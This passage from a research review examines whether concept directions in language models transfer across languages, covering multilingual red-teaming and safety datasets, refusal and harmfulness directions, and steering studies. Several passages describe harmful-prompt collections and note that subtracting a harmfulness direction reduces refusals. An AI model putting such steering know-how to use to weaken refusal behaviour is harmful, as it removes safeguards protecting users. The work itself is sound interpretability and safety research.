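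"Robust" means, among other things, that the effect stayed significant whichever of the 17 model families was left out. The figure for Exam-ET is small partly because model size and reading score already accounted for 95.4% of the variation. The 3.5% for SwedishFacts was not significant (p = 0.242).

The design separates language, knowledge and locality as far as the available tests allow. The reading score controls for how well a model knows the language. The two Swedish pairings control for language more directly, because they use the same models and the same translated test. Assuming no ties, Skolprov ranks about 94% of model pairs in the same order as the translated test, while SwedishFacts does so for only 76%, and language can't explain that difference.

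Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score to the regression to control for knowledge of MMLU's content. Translated MMLU still helped predict the native score in six of the seven pairings, all except SwedishFacts (p = 0.092). The translated test therefore measures something beyond familiarity with the English one.

To measure locality, Thellmann and colleagues estimated the share of questions in each test that require knowledge of a particular culture or region. GPT-5.2 labelled the questions and agreed with the majority of three native annotators on 90.6% of 500 questions. The share is 14.3% in Skolprov, 95.4% in the Danish tests and 97.8% in SwedishFacts. A high share doesn't always make the translated test a poor substitute. It isn't one for NRK-Quiz, which has many questions about Norway. The researchers conclude that how well the translated test substitutes for a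 native one depends on how much the native test's content overlaps with MMLU's.

SwedishFacts is also the only test with open-ended answers, so its format could explain part of the result. Format doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because translated MMLU added almost nothing on the Danish tests, which are multiple-choice. The conclusion is also limited by the use of a single translation system and a narrow range of languages.

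Thellmann and colleagues didn't translate the native questions, so their results combine the effects of translation and content. Similarly, if native and translated Swedish texts give different concept directions, the difference may come from translation style, from what the texts are about, or from both.

### Three safety datasets as raw material

Aya Red-teaming is the closest to a native-authored contrastive dataset. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts around a list of harm categories, which produced 7,419 prompts. The writers also translated their own prompts into English. For a separate test set, the researchers machine-translated the English prompts into the other languages. A researcher can therefore compare native harmful prompts with translated ones in each of those languages.

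Both versions contain only harmful prompts, so the harmless class is missing. The original Hindi prompts were in Latin letters, and the researchers replaced them with Google Translate's transliterations, so a comparison between Hindi and another language could reflect transliteration errors as well as meaning.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 entries in 12 languages, some native, some translated and some transcreated. Much of the native text comes from forums and social media. For the transcreated part, a language model translated English items, evaluated the results and revised them before people reviewed them. In samples checked by hand, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of Bengali items and 36% of Malay ones. The full process reduced these error rates to 12% and 3%.

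LinguaSafe also includes harmless prompts that look risky, which could serve as the opposite class. But a researcher would have to take both classes from the same kinds of source, rather than contrast harmful forum posts with harmless transcreated questions, for example. Ning and colleagues used two safety classifiers to find harmful native text. If those classifiers miss harm expressed in local slang, the texts they select will be the ones most like harmful English.

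*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers the best control of topic but isn't native-authored. It covers ten countries, each with one language. For each of 50 types of harm per country, a language model wrote 16 requests in the local language, another model helped to narrow them to four, and two native speakers chose the final three. Half of the types, such as phone scams, are the same in every country, and the rest are local, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that Korean tenants pay. Each country therefore has 75 requests on shared subjects and 75 on local ones. A researcher could compute a separate direction for each group and see whether only the local directions differ between countries. The dataset also contains 450 attack prompts per country, but these hide each request in a long disguise, which would add features of its own.

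### Separating topic from language

The most effective way to control topic is to match the two classes within each language. If a writer who asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated also writes a harmless question about Badjao schools, the topic occurs in both classes and mostly cancels. Filipino and English writers can then choose different topics without adding much to the difference between the two languages' directions. Having the same person write both questions also removes differences in personal style between the classes.

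Matching across languages is less important but still useful. A researcher can draw the same number of texts from each harm category and match their lengths in tokens. Some topics, such as *jeonse* fraud, have no counterpart elsewhere. Leaving out such topics makes the languages more comparable, but the result then applies only to harms they share.

Translating native non-English prompts into English can show whether topic explains a low cosine. Suppose native English and native Filipino prompts give directions with a cosine of 0.60 (an invented number). The researcher translates the Filipino prompts into English, computes a third direction from them and compares it with the native English one. If the cosine is still about 0.60, the difference probably comes from what the Filipino writers chose to write about, and the model may treat the two languages alike. If it rises to 0.85, most of the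 difference came from the language of the text. Translation style may account for part of any remaining gap.

The Aya writers' own English translations make this test possible for seven languages once someone adds harmless prompts.

### A two-by-two design within one language

To find out how much translation changes a direction, a researcher can hold the language constant. Suppose the concept is harmfulness and the language is Serbian. The researcher collects 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts by Serbian writers, and the same numbers translated from English. Half of each set gives a direction, and the other half is for testing. Each direction is then tested on both kinds of text, with results such as these invented AUROC values:

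| Direction computed from | Tested on native texts | Tested on translated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Native texts | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Translated texts | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Scores in the same column are comparable because they come from the same test texts. Comparing across a row would mix the quality of the direction with the difficulty of the test, and translated texts may be easier. The translated direction scores 0.16 lower than the native one on native texts, and the native direction scores 0.07 lower than the translated one on translated texts. With 100 test texts per class, the margin of error for the score of 0.76 is about ±0.07, so the 0.16 gap is unlikely to be chance, but the 0.07 gap is less certain.

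The cosine between the two directions can reveal differences that AUROC misses. Suppose the split-half agreement is 0.81 for native texts and 0.90 for translated ones. The highest expected cosine is then $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.90}$, or about 0.85. If the measured cosine is 0.51, it is only 0.60 of that maximum, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference between the directions. Under the earlier model, which treats a direction as a sum of parts, the source-specific part of each direction would be about 0.8 times as long as the concept part.

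Other results would lead to other conclusions:

| Loss compared with the other direction in the same column | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No loss in either column, and a cosine near the ceiling | Translation changes the direction little |
| No loss in either column, but a cosine well below the ceiling | The directions differ in ways that don't affect classification |
| Only the translated direction loses, on native texts | It relies on a cue that native texts lack, such as translation style or a difference between the English sources |
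| Only the native direction loses, on translated texts | It relies on local topics or expressions, or translation has removed part of the concept |
| Each direction loses on the other source | The two datasets probably differ in content |

The invented example is closest to the third row. A direction like the one from the translated data would be a poor basis for comparing Serbian with English, because the cue it relies on may come from the English data.

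The design can't separate translation style from topic by itself, since the translated texts also have English topics. A third set, made by translating the native Serbian texts into English and back, can help because it keeps the Serbian topics but acquires the marks of translation. If its direction stays close to the native one, topic is the better explanation for the gap between native and translated texts.

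### The closest existing test

Oppong and colleagues came close to this design in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started with English questions that a model should refuse to answer. Native speakers corrected Google's translations and then rewrote them to suit local readers. The researchers computed one direction from the literal versions and another from the localized ones, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.95 to 0.996. Their cosines with the English direction were far lower, at about 0.46 for Swahili in Llama and between −0.15 and 0.14 for the other eleven combinations of language and model.

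Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand both versions but don't connect either one to their English safety mechanism. Their choice of harmless texts makes both results hard to interpret. They compute the literal and localized directions by subtracting the same average of harmless texts, so both directions include anything that distinguishes those texts from all the harmful questions. If the remaining parts had a cosine of only 0.8, a shared part 1.7 times as long would raise the overall cosine to 0.95.

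The harmless texts could also have lowered the similarity with English. The English ones come from a collection of safety prompts, while the Twi ones come from a corpus of parallel English and Twi sentences. The English direction may therefore contain the difference between two kinds of prompts, while the Twi direction may contain the difference between questions and ordinary sentences. These differences could hide a harmfulness direction that the languages share. The models' poor knowledge of the languages could hide it too, and Oppong and colleagues point out that the models split Amharic into many small tokens.

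Even with better harmless texts, this wouldn't be a test of native writing, because the localized questions began as translations.

### Few studies use native text

Very few studies have computed concept directions from native-authored text in several languages. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, come closest. They used eight human-written datasets, including English Reddit comments, eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays, Hindi short stories and Italian YouTube comments. For each emotion, they compared the average activation in these datasets with the average in a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions.

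In the base version of Llama, the average cosine was 0.84 for both English and non-English datasets. In the version trained to follow instructions, it was 0.93 for English and 0.94 for non-English. The largest gap in any model was 0.88 against 0.83. The English datasets are a useful baseline because they also differ from the synthetic one in source and style. Changing the language as well made little difference.

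This is encouraging evidence for shared emotion representations, because translation can't explain the similarity. But the comparison is between each language and the synthetic data, not directly between languages such as Hindi and Italian. The cosines also need a baseline from mismatched emotions, such as Hindi anger and synthetic joy, to show how much of the similarity is specific to each emotion. Linear classifiers on the same activations correctly classified only 39 to 47% of the human-written texts.

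Two other studies avoid translated data but don't compute directions for a concept like harmfulness. *The Score Is Not the Structure* trained its probes for subject-verb agreement on separate sentence pairs in each language. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used separate sets of labelled sentences in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian to extract function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. These vectors represent the task of naming emotions rather than any particular emotion. The English vector raised Qwen3-8B's score for recognizing emotions in German from 16.9 to 44.1 out of 100, slightly above the 41.9 it reached with the German vector.

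No published study seems to have compared directions computed from native-authored and translated text within one language, using separate harmless texts for each. One reason may be a lack of suitable data. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 and found that they tend to rely on translated English prompts.

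### The cost in languages with few writers

Translation is cheap. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports a cost of 3,000 dollars for two rounds of professional proofreading of Google's translations for XSafety, a safety test in ten languages. LinguaSafe's overview lists about 28,000 entries in XSafety, so the proofreading cost just over ten cents per entry. *All Languages Matter* also warns that translated sentences may not represent the harms of other cultures.

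A native dataset for one concept doesn't have to be large. With data as noisy as the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, a split-half agreement of 0.9 requires about 90 texts per class in each half, or 360 texts per language. If that is too many, a researcher can compute the direction from translated texts and use native texts only to test it. About 100 native texts per class would be enough to detect a large drop like the one in the Serbian example.

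The number of writers may limit native-authored data more than the number of texts. Even when everyone writes both classes, a direction computed from two or three people's texts may reflect their interests and phrasing, much as Kuli's emotion directions reflected the speakers' voices. Splitting the data by writer would show how large this effect is, but each half needs at least two writers. In a language such as Bashkir, finding four people who can write and check harmful prompts may be harder than paying for the texts.

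## Does transfer of probes and steering rule out a surface explanation?

Better datasets remove surface confounds before a researcher computes a direction, and steering offers a way to rule them out afterwards. Suppose a researcher adds an English negation direction while a model processes a Chinese sentence, and the model's translation then has the opposite meaning. The direction must contain something that the model uses to process Chinese. "Not" and 不 share no characters, and a trace of English spelling shouldn't reverse the meaning of a Chinese sentence. So names or punctuation can't explain steering that works across scripts, even if they explain a high cosine similarity.

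The transfer of probes and steering across languages is the best argument against a surface explanation, and it largely rules out spelling. It is a weaker argument against features such as genre or style, which can themselves change the behavior that the researcher measures.

### Which surface features steering ignores

In the earlier model, language $A$'s direction is $c_A + k\,s + m\,u_A$: the concept, a shared surface part and a surface part specific to $A$. If $u_A$ has no effect in language $B$, a small push of strength $\alpha$ along this direction changes the behavior in $B$ by roughly

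$$\Delta_B \approx \alpha\left(\gamma_B\, c_A \cdot c_B + \rho_B\, k\right)$$

Here $\gamma_B$ is how strongly the behavior responds to the concept in language $B$, and $\rho_B$ is how strongly it responds to the shared surface part.

When $\rho_B$ is zero, the surface part has no effect, however large it is. With $k$ = 2, the directions for two unrelated concepts would have a cosine of 0.8, but the direction from one language would have no effect in the other. The dominant coordinate in Gemma-3-4B's negation directions is a real example of this.

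When $\rho_B$ is not zero, steering can mislead in the same way as a cosine. With $\gamma_B = 1$, $\rho_B = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, two unrelated concepts produce a change of $\alpha$, the same as a fully shared concept with no surface part. Suppose a researcher takes polite texts from business letters and rude ones from chat messages, in both English and Thai. Steering with the English direction may then make Thai replies read more like letters, and a judge may rate them as more polite.

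Probe transfer is weaker evidence against a surface explanation than steering transfer, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. A negation probe could rely partly on the extra length of negated sentences and still transfer to Chinese, but adding length information to the activations would not make the model insert a "not". Nguyen and colleagues found that probes identified negation perfectly across a much wider range of layers than the range where steering worked best.

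### Negation in eight languages

The study by Nguyen and colleagues has the fewest surface confounds of the recent steering studies. GPT-5.4-mini wrote its sentence pairs separately in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, so the pairs in one language are not translations of those in another. The prompts covered the same twenty everyday subjects in each language, which could make the content similar, but both sentences in a pair have the same subject. The test sentences shared no verbs or adjectives with the sentences used to find the directions.

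The researchers didn't control for shared tokens, and English, French and Vietnamese all use Latin letters. But they also tested the English direction, unadjusted, on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. In three models, it inserted negation in 86 to 100% of cases and removed it in 88 to 99%. Russian, Hindi and Arabic use other scripts, so shared spelling is a very poor explanation for this transfer.

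An output counted as a success only if it was in the requested language and kept the rest of the content, so a direction that just garbled the text or switched the language would have failed.

They also used 216 longer sentences with the same content in all four original languages. Here the directions came from unrelated short sentences, so shared items could not have helped. The English direction inserted negation in 84 to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and in 58 to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B.

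Some of the English direction's success might depend on English output, because the models translated every non-English sentence into English. This is less likely because the researchers added the direction only at the tokens of the source sentence, so the effect had to pass through the model's processing of that sentence. They also applied the other languages' directions to English sentences that the models translated into Vietnamese. Over all combinations of different languages, the average success rate was between 80% and 95% in every model. Still, every test used English as the source or output language.

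The direction might also represent only a separate negative word, such as "not", rather than negation itself. Nguyen and colleagues found 44 cases where the Chinese sentence contained 不 but the model's English translation used a prefix or an opposite, such as "unwilling" for 不愿意 (not willing). Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them (68%). For example, "We are unwilling to participate" became "We want to participate". So the direction affects more than the word "not". But the prefixes and opposites were in the English output, and every Chinese source had an ordinary negative word. These cases also come from tests within one language, so they are evidence of what the direction does but not of how well it transfers.

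### Subject–verb agreement in seventeen languages

The evidence for subject-verb agreement is harder to interpret. *The Score Is Not the Structure*, from October 2026, used sentence pairs that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, as in "the keys are" and "the keys is". The pairs came from MultiBLiMP, an existing collection with separate sentences for each language. The probes used XGLM-1.7B's middle-layer activation at the verb.

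The probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic failed in their own languages, getting only 38 to 50% right. Dropping these four languages weakened the correlation between transfer and syntactic distance from −0.66 to −0.47. But they were also four of the five languages most distant from the rest, and narrowing the range of distances can weaken a correlation by itself. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the failed probes caused the whole change. With only thirteen languages left, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.77 to +0.18.

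Script could also contribute to the original correlation. Three of the four languages where probes failed use non-Latin scripts, and the regressions include syntactic distance but not script or token overlap.

The steering test measured the ratio of the model's probability for the correct sentence to its probability for the incorrect one. A language's own direction raised the logarithm of this ratio by 6.21 more than random directions of the same size did, and a direction from another language raised it by 2.85 more. Relative to random directions, the language's own direction multiplied the ratio by about 500 on average, and the other language's direction by about 17.

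Steering with a direction taken from another language beat the random baseline in 223 of the 272 ordered pairs of languages. Eleven of the seventeen languages use Latin script, two use Cyrillic, two use Arabic, and the other two each have a script of their own, so the two languages share a script in 114 pairs and use different scripts in 158. Even if all 114 same-script pairs were among the successes, steering worked in at least 109 of the other 158, so shared spelling can't be the general explanation here either.

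Steering had no clear relationship with distance. After subtracting the random baseline, the correlation was −0.22, with p = 0.155 when languages were the units. Treating the 272 pairs as independent would give p = 0.0006, but each language appears in 32 of them.

It is doubtful that the whole effect is specific to agreement, because directions from all seventeen languages beat the random baseline on average, including the four whose probes had failed. Those probes may have learned something about agreement that their accuracy didn't reveal, or the directions may also have made the model favor common word forms in general, which would help the correct sentence too. Comparing against random directions can't distinguish these explanations, because random directions contain neither agreement nor anything else typical of the sentences. The paper suggests a stricter baseline, directions from probes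 trained on shuffled labels, but does not test it.

### Metaphors and image captions

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, computed directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. The two classes came from different kinds of text. The figurative examples were from existing human-annotated datasets, including collections of tweets, while the literal examples were image captions. The models then continued a new caption, and another language model judged whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

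Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, borrowed directions raised the rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, about 5 for idiom and irony, and 1.0 for sarcasm. In Bengali, the gains were close to zero in two of the four models.

Chinese and Bengali share few tokens with the other languages, so spelling is again an unlikely cause. Genre is a more serious problem because, in every language, the direction contains the difference between captions and another kind of writing. Moving away from caption style might be enough to produce more metaphors. The literal examples may also overlap in content, since the English, Chinese, Spanish and German captions all come from versions of one collection, COCO, and some may describe the same pictures.

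As a control, Liu and colleagues steered English and Chinese output with the average direction for the *other* figures of speech, taken from other languages. This raised the rate from 16.1% to 22.8%, compared with 25.3% when they used the intended figure's direction. Almost three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to the intended figure and could come from figurative language in general or from genre.

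Two smaller tests favor the first explanation, at least for metaphor. When the researchers replaced the captions with examples of other kinds from the figurative datasets, borrowed directions still raised the metaphor rate in Qwen3-8B from 33.7% to 65.3%. They also computed directions from 50 sentence pairs per language, in which both sentences had nearly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." The Chinese direction raised the metaphor rate in English from 30% to 83%, and the English direction raised it in Chinese from 49% to 83%. A difference between tweets and captions can't explain this. However, the same language model wrote the pairs and judged the results, so both depend on what it classifies as a metaphor.

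Steering also raised the share of outputs with poor coherence in Qwen3-8B from 1.5% to 20.9%. If only reasonably coherent outputs count, the rate of the intended figure rose from 8.5% to 17.9%, rather than to 20.0%.

### Moving a word's meaning from German to Chinese

Activation patching, which Körner and colleagues also used, copies activations from one run of a model into another, so it doesn't need contrastive datasets. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the activations at the German word for "book" into the position of the French word for "lemon", from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer in the first half of the model, the model usually produced the Chinese word for "book".

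A further test separated language from meaning by copying a single activation at the end of the prompt. Copying it at early layers left the output as "lemon" in Chinese. Copying it at layers 12 to 16 made the model write "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", and copying it at later layers produced "libro", the Italian word for "book". The output language was therefore determined at earlier layers than the word.

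Dumas and colleagues rejected any pair of concepts whose words shared a starting token in the test languages, so that one answer couldn't count as the other. Using Chinese as the output language is a stronger safeguard, because a model can't produce 书 (book) by copying letters from "Buch". However, both prompts had the same format, with five solved translations.

The researchers then averaged the activations for one concept over five prompts with different pairs of languages. The model translated the concept better from this average than from a single prompt. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging across languages should have produced a useless mixture. One of the five source words was Chinese, which may have helped the model answer in Chinese. But in another test, the model also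 wrote slightly better English definitions from averages that included no English words than from a single language.

This is good evidence that the models share the meanings of simple words across scripts, but it covers only easily pictured concepts, such as books and lemons, in a translation task. A concept such as harmfulness is a property of a whole request, and no single word conveys it across prompts.

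### Is the shared direction English?

Successful transfer doesn't show that a representation is neutral between languages. Schut and colleagues argue that models choose many words in English first. They applied the logit lens, which converts the activation at a middle layer into the token that the model would produce if it stopped there. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs.

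Mandarin is the clearest case because shared spelling affects the results in the other languages. When "water" appears while a model generates a Dutch sentence, it may be English or Dutch. Schut and colleagues marked such words in their logit-lens results. Their main steering results don't separate them, although the target words include "bus", "film", "radio" and "menu", which are spelled the same in English, Dutch and French. Steering counted as a success if the target word appeared in the output, so an English direction could succeed in Dutch just by making the English token more likely. This can't explain the steering results in Mandarin, which doesn't share these spellings.

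The sentences were not a major source of overlap. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each word in each language, and native speakers corrected them. The printed examples differ in content between languages.

Schut and colleagues found that English directions worked best, and reason that directions from all languages would work equally well if the space were neutral. But noise could produce the same ranking even if all the languages share one direction. If the model separates English texts more clearly, the direction estimated from them will be closer to the shared one.

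Results from averaging directions across languages give this explanation some support. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared concept part and an independent language-specific part of the same length. A single direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, while the average of five has a cosine of 0.91. Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from every language except the one they were steering. This average steered at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. Removing the component along this average from the language's own direction made steering worse in all 24.

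Averaging across languages can't remove a surface part that all the languages share, such as the difference between captions and tweets. It does suggest that the success of English directions needn't mean the model works internally in English, because a shared direction that is easiest to estimate from English text would give similar steering results.

### What successful transfer leaves open

If steering changes the intended behavior across scripts, the similarity between directions can't come only from features that don't affect that behavior, such as shared names, punctuation and dominant coordinates. Other confounds can remain when the script changes.

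If one class of a contrastive dataset contains more requests for a certain task, the direction computed from that dataset could carry the task into other languages. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted vectors that make a model translate a word, using examples from English into a single other language. A vector from English–French, English–German or English–Spanish examples also moved the correct translations up the model's ranking in Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For "password", the words that gained the most probability in Gemma-2-2B were Italian, French, Spanish and Russian. The vector represents the task of translating, not the concept of a password or the choice of French.

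Translated datasets such as PolyRefuse can cause a related problem, because translation can carry the same accidental difference between harmful and harmless requests into every language's direction. If that difference doesn't affect refusal, it won't affect the steering results. But suppose the model refuses blunt commands more often, and the harmful class contains more of them. The English direction could then cause refusals in Thai by making harmless requests seem more like commands to the model. This would show that the model uses the same cue for refusal across languages, but not that the cue is harmfulness.

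Testing on other translated requests from the same collections may not reveal a surface confound. If the new harmful requests are also mostly commands, subtracting the direction will reduce refusals whether it represents harmfulness or commands. Translated requests may also be easier to steer than native ones because they keep the phrasing of the English data.

Steering tests also need to check the output language. Schut and colleagues blended activations for the same fact in two languages and found that the models most often answered in English. Steering with an English direction could also switch the output to English, and a test that only looks for an English keyword might count that switch as a success. Nguyen and colleagues' language check prevents this.

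### Why failed transfer doesn't prove separate concepts

In the formula for steering, the effect of the concept depends on $\gamma_B$ as well as on how similar the two languages' concepts are. If the model can't turn the concept into behavior in language $B$, $\gamma_B$ is zero and even a perfectly shared direction does nothing. Liu and colleagues' results for Bengali may be an example. The table shows how often the intended figure of speech appeared:

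| Model | Bengali: no steering | Bengali: own direction | Bengali: borrowed | German: no steering | German: own direction | German: borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9% | 9.0% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 28.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 24.4% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

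In Qwen3-8B, Bengali's own direction had little effect either, so the failure of directions from other languages is weak evidence that the concepts differ. The model may be poor at figurative Bengali. When explicitly prompted for the figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced it in 20.8% of cases in Bengali, compared with 65.7% in German. Ministral produced it in 61.1% of cases in Bengali, and directions from other languages worked better in that model. The judge was also less accurate in Bengali, which could have hidden some successes.

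Directions computed from Bengali texts worked well in Qwen3-8B's other languages, raising the rate by 18.9 points on average. Entirely separate concepts could not easily explain this, because the similarity between two concept parts is symmetric. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Llama-3.1-8B. The French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences, while the English direction removed it from at least 77% of sentences in every language. Something other than the similarity of the concepts must cause this asymmetry, such as noise in the French direction or a poorly chosen steering strength.

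Steering strength can greatly affect the result. At layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, the English direction inserted negation into 9% of English sentences at a strength of 2, 97% at a strength of 4 and 67% at a strength of 6. A researcher who tried only the lowest strength would have concluded that the direction barely worked even in its own language. The best strength and layer may differ between languages.

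Failed probe transfer is no more conclusive. The source probe may not work in its own language, as in the agreement study, or an offset between the languages may put the threshold in the wrong place.

Little overlap between SAE features can also be misleading. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found shared features for grammatical concepts. According to Nguyen and colleagues, however, its features for negation were only weakly shared, and it did not test whether they affected the output. Nguyen and colleagues later found single features that controlled negation in several languages. The studies used different models and SAEs, so their results don't contradict each other, but weak sharing in one SAE doesn't settle whether languages share a concept. Strong sharing alone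 wouldn't rule out an effect of tokens the languages have in common, either. Comparing very different languages makes that explanation less likely, and steering with the feature tests it more directly.

The best evidence for separate concepts would be a language whose own direction works when directions borrowed from other languages don't. Even then, its own direction may work better because it contains local features of genre or style that affect the behavior and that borrowed directions lack. In Ministral, Bengali's own direction raised the rate by 12.3 points, and borrowed directions raised it by 5.0. The gap could mean that Bengali figures of speech are partly different, or that the Bengali direction also captured the style of the Bengali texts.

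## How should a comparison be designed to separate meaning from form?

Steering tests a direction that a researcher has already found, but a good choice of languages and texts can remove many confounds beforehand. The most obvious choice is a pair of languages with no script in common, such as Polish and Korean, because names and cognates are then written differently. But the two languages still share some tokens, and they usually differ in ancestry and amount of training data as well as in script, so a convincing design combines several controls.

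### What script-disjoint pairs still share

In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four pairs of languages share, giving common tokens more weight. English and Spanish overlapped clearly, while the overlap for Russian–Polish, Hindi–Urdu and Tamil–Malayalam was at or near zero. But they first discarded punctuation and lines that mixed languages. That makes sense for estimating how much vocabulary could transfer between two languages. In a comparison of concept directions, the discarded tokens are the main concern because the texts still contain them.

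Polish and Korean, for example, use the same full stop, exclamation mark and digits. Korean writers also leave some brand names (such as "DHL"), abbreviations and English words in Latin letters.

Some languages share tokens even when they have no characters in common. Many tokenizers can split a letter into bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, if they have no token for the letter. In the standard encoding, every Hindi, Tamil or Thai letter takes three bytes, and the first is always 224, so the three languages share a token when their letters are split this way. This is most likely in languages that the tokenizer covers poorly.

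Chat templates add another source of overlap because they wrap every request in fixed tokens, such as a marker for the start of the reply. Researchers often read activations at one of these tokens because it comes after the whole request. The token is the same in every language and both classes, so its input vector cancels in a difference in means.

Activations at a shared token can still differ a great deal in later layers. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to identify which of five languages a sentence was in from its last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy was at chance (20%) on the input vectors and at least 99.5% after the first layer. The bigger concern with template tokens is that an activation just before the reply may reflect what the model is about to write, so two harmfulness directions could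 be similar because the model is about to refuse in both languages. Reading the activation at the end of the request as well would show whether the similarity depends on the template.

Different scripts can also make a shared concept look less shared, because they often change the number of tokens. The same sentence may take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English, according to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), and the cosine between activations averaged over all tokens depends on length. The tokenizer's vocabulary also matters. *Alignment without Transfer* compared English–German models that differed only in their tokenizers, and looked for the first layer where at least 90% of sentences were closest to their own translations. This was layer 13 when the vocabulary covered 419 languages and layer 10 when it covered only English and German.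 A researcher who looked at a single layer could mistake this effect of the tokenizer for a difference between concepts.

### A token audit

A token audit finds the shared tokens that could affect a comparison. Let $\delta_A(t)$ and $\delta_B(t)$ be the differences in token $t$'s frequency between the classes in languages $A$ and $B$. At the model's input, a shared token with embedding $e_t$ contributes

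$$\delta_A(t)\,\delta_B(t)\,\lVert e_t\rVert^2$$

to the dot product of the two directions. The product $\delta_A(t)\,\delta_B(t)$ is therefore a good weight for ranking shared tokens. A positive weight means that the token makes the directions more similar, and a negative weight means that it makes them less similar.

Suppose the concept is annoyance, and the texts are annoyed and pleased messages to a shop in Polish and Korean. The table gives invented frequencies per 1,000 tokens:

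| Token | Polish: annoyed | Polish: pleased | Korean: annoyed | Korean: pleased | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ! | 24 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 150 |
| DHL | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| . | 60 | 62 | 55 | 54 | −2 |
| , | 45 | 41 | 12 | 13 | −4 |

The full stop is the most common shared token but hardly matters. The digit 5 matters more, perhaps because pleased customers mention five stars. *LocUS* (2026) finds the words typical of a property with a related score, $p^{+}\log(p^{+}/p^{-})$, where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are a word's probabilities in the two classes. It then drops words with non-ASCII characters, which would remove the whole Korean vocabulary.

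Next, the researcher removes the texts that contain the heaviest tokens, along with their partners in the other class, and recomputes both directions. Smaller datasets give noisier directions, so the researcher repeats this with the same number of pairs removed at random. If the cosine between the directions falls further when the texts with heavy tokens are removed, those tokens or something that accompanies them had raised it. For instance, messages with exclamation marks may also be angrier, so replacing the marks with full stops is a cleaner test than removing the messages.

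Another option is to keep the texts and remove the token's direction from the concept direction. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did this after finding that the output direction for "Imagine" made up about 10% of the length of a direction for analogies in Gemma. Strong steering with the original direction made the model repeat "Imagine". Removing the components for such tokens stopped the repetition, preserved the steering effect and shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%.

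The weights are exact only at the input, so a low weight doesn't prove that a token is harmless in later layers.

### Crossing script with relatedness

Languages that share a script are often related, because scripts spread between neighbors and neighboring languages often have a common ancestor. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* compared several measures of language similarity, including token overlap, the share of cognates and grammatical features. The measures all correlated positively with each other, and the study had too little data to estimate their separate effects.

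A much larger study, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025), did find separate effects of script and language family. It estimated how much training on one language helps a model learn another, for all pairs of 38 languages. A score of 0 means no effect, and a negative score means interference. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, and being in the same family also raised the score. But the study measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, and its scores describe learning rather than the similarity of concept directions.

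The amount of training data is also confounded with script, since Latin-script languages make up most of the web. In Mathewson's translation model, the difference between two concepts had an average cosine with the cross-language average of 0.89 in languages with plenty of data and 0.80 in the others. Ivanova's three added languages all use Cyrillic, but only the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, so script can't be the only factor.

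A grid of language pairs can partly separate these factors. This one compares Polish with four other languages:

| | Closely related to Polish | Unrelated to Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Same script | Czech | Vietnamese |
| Different script | Ukrainian | Korean |

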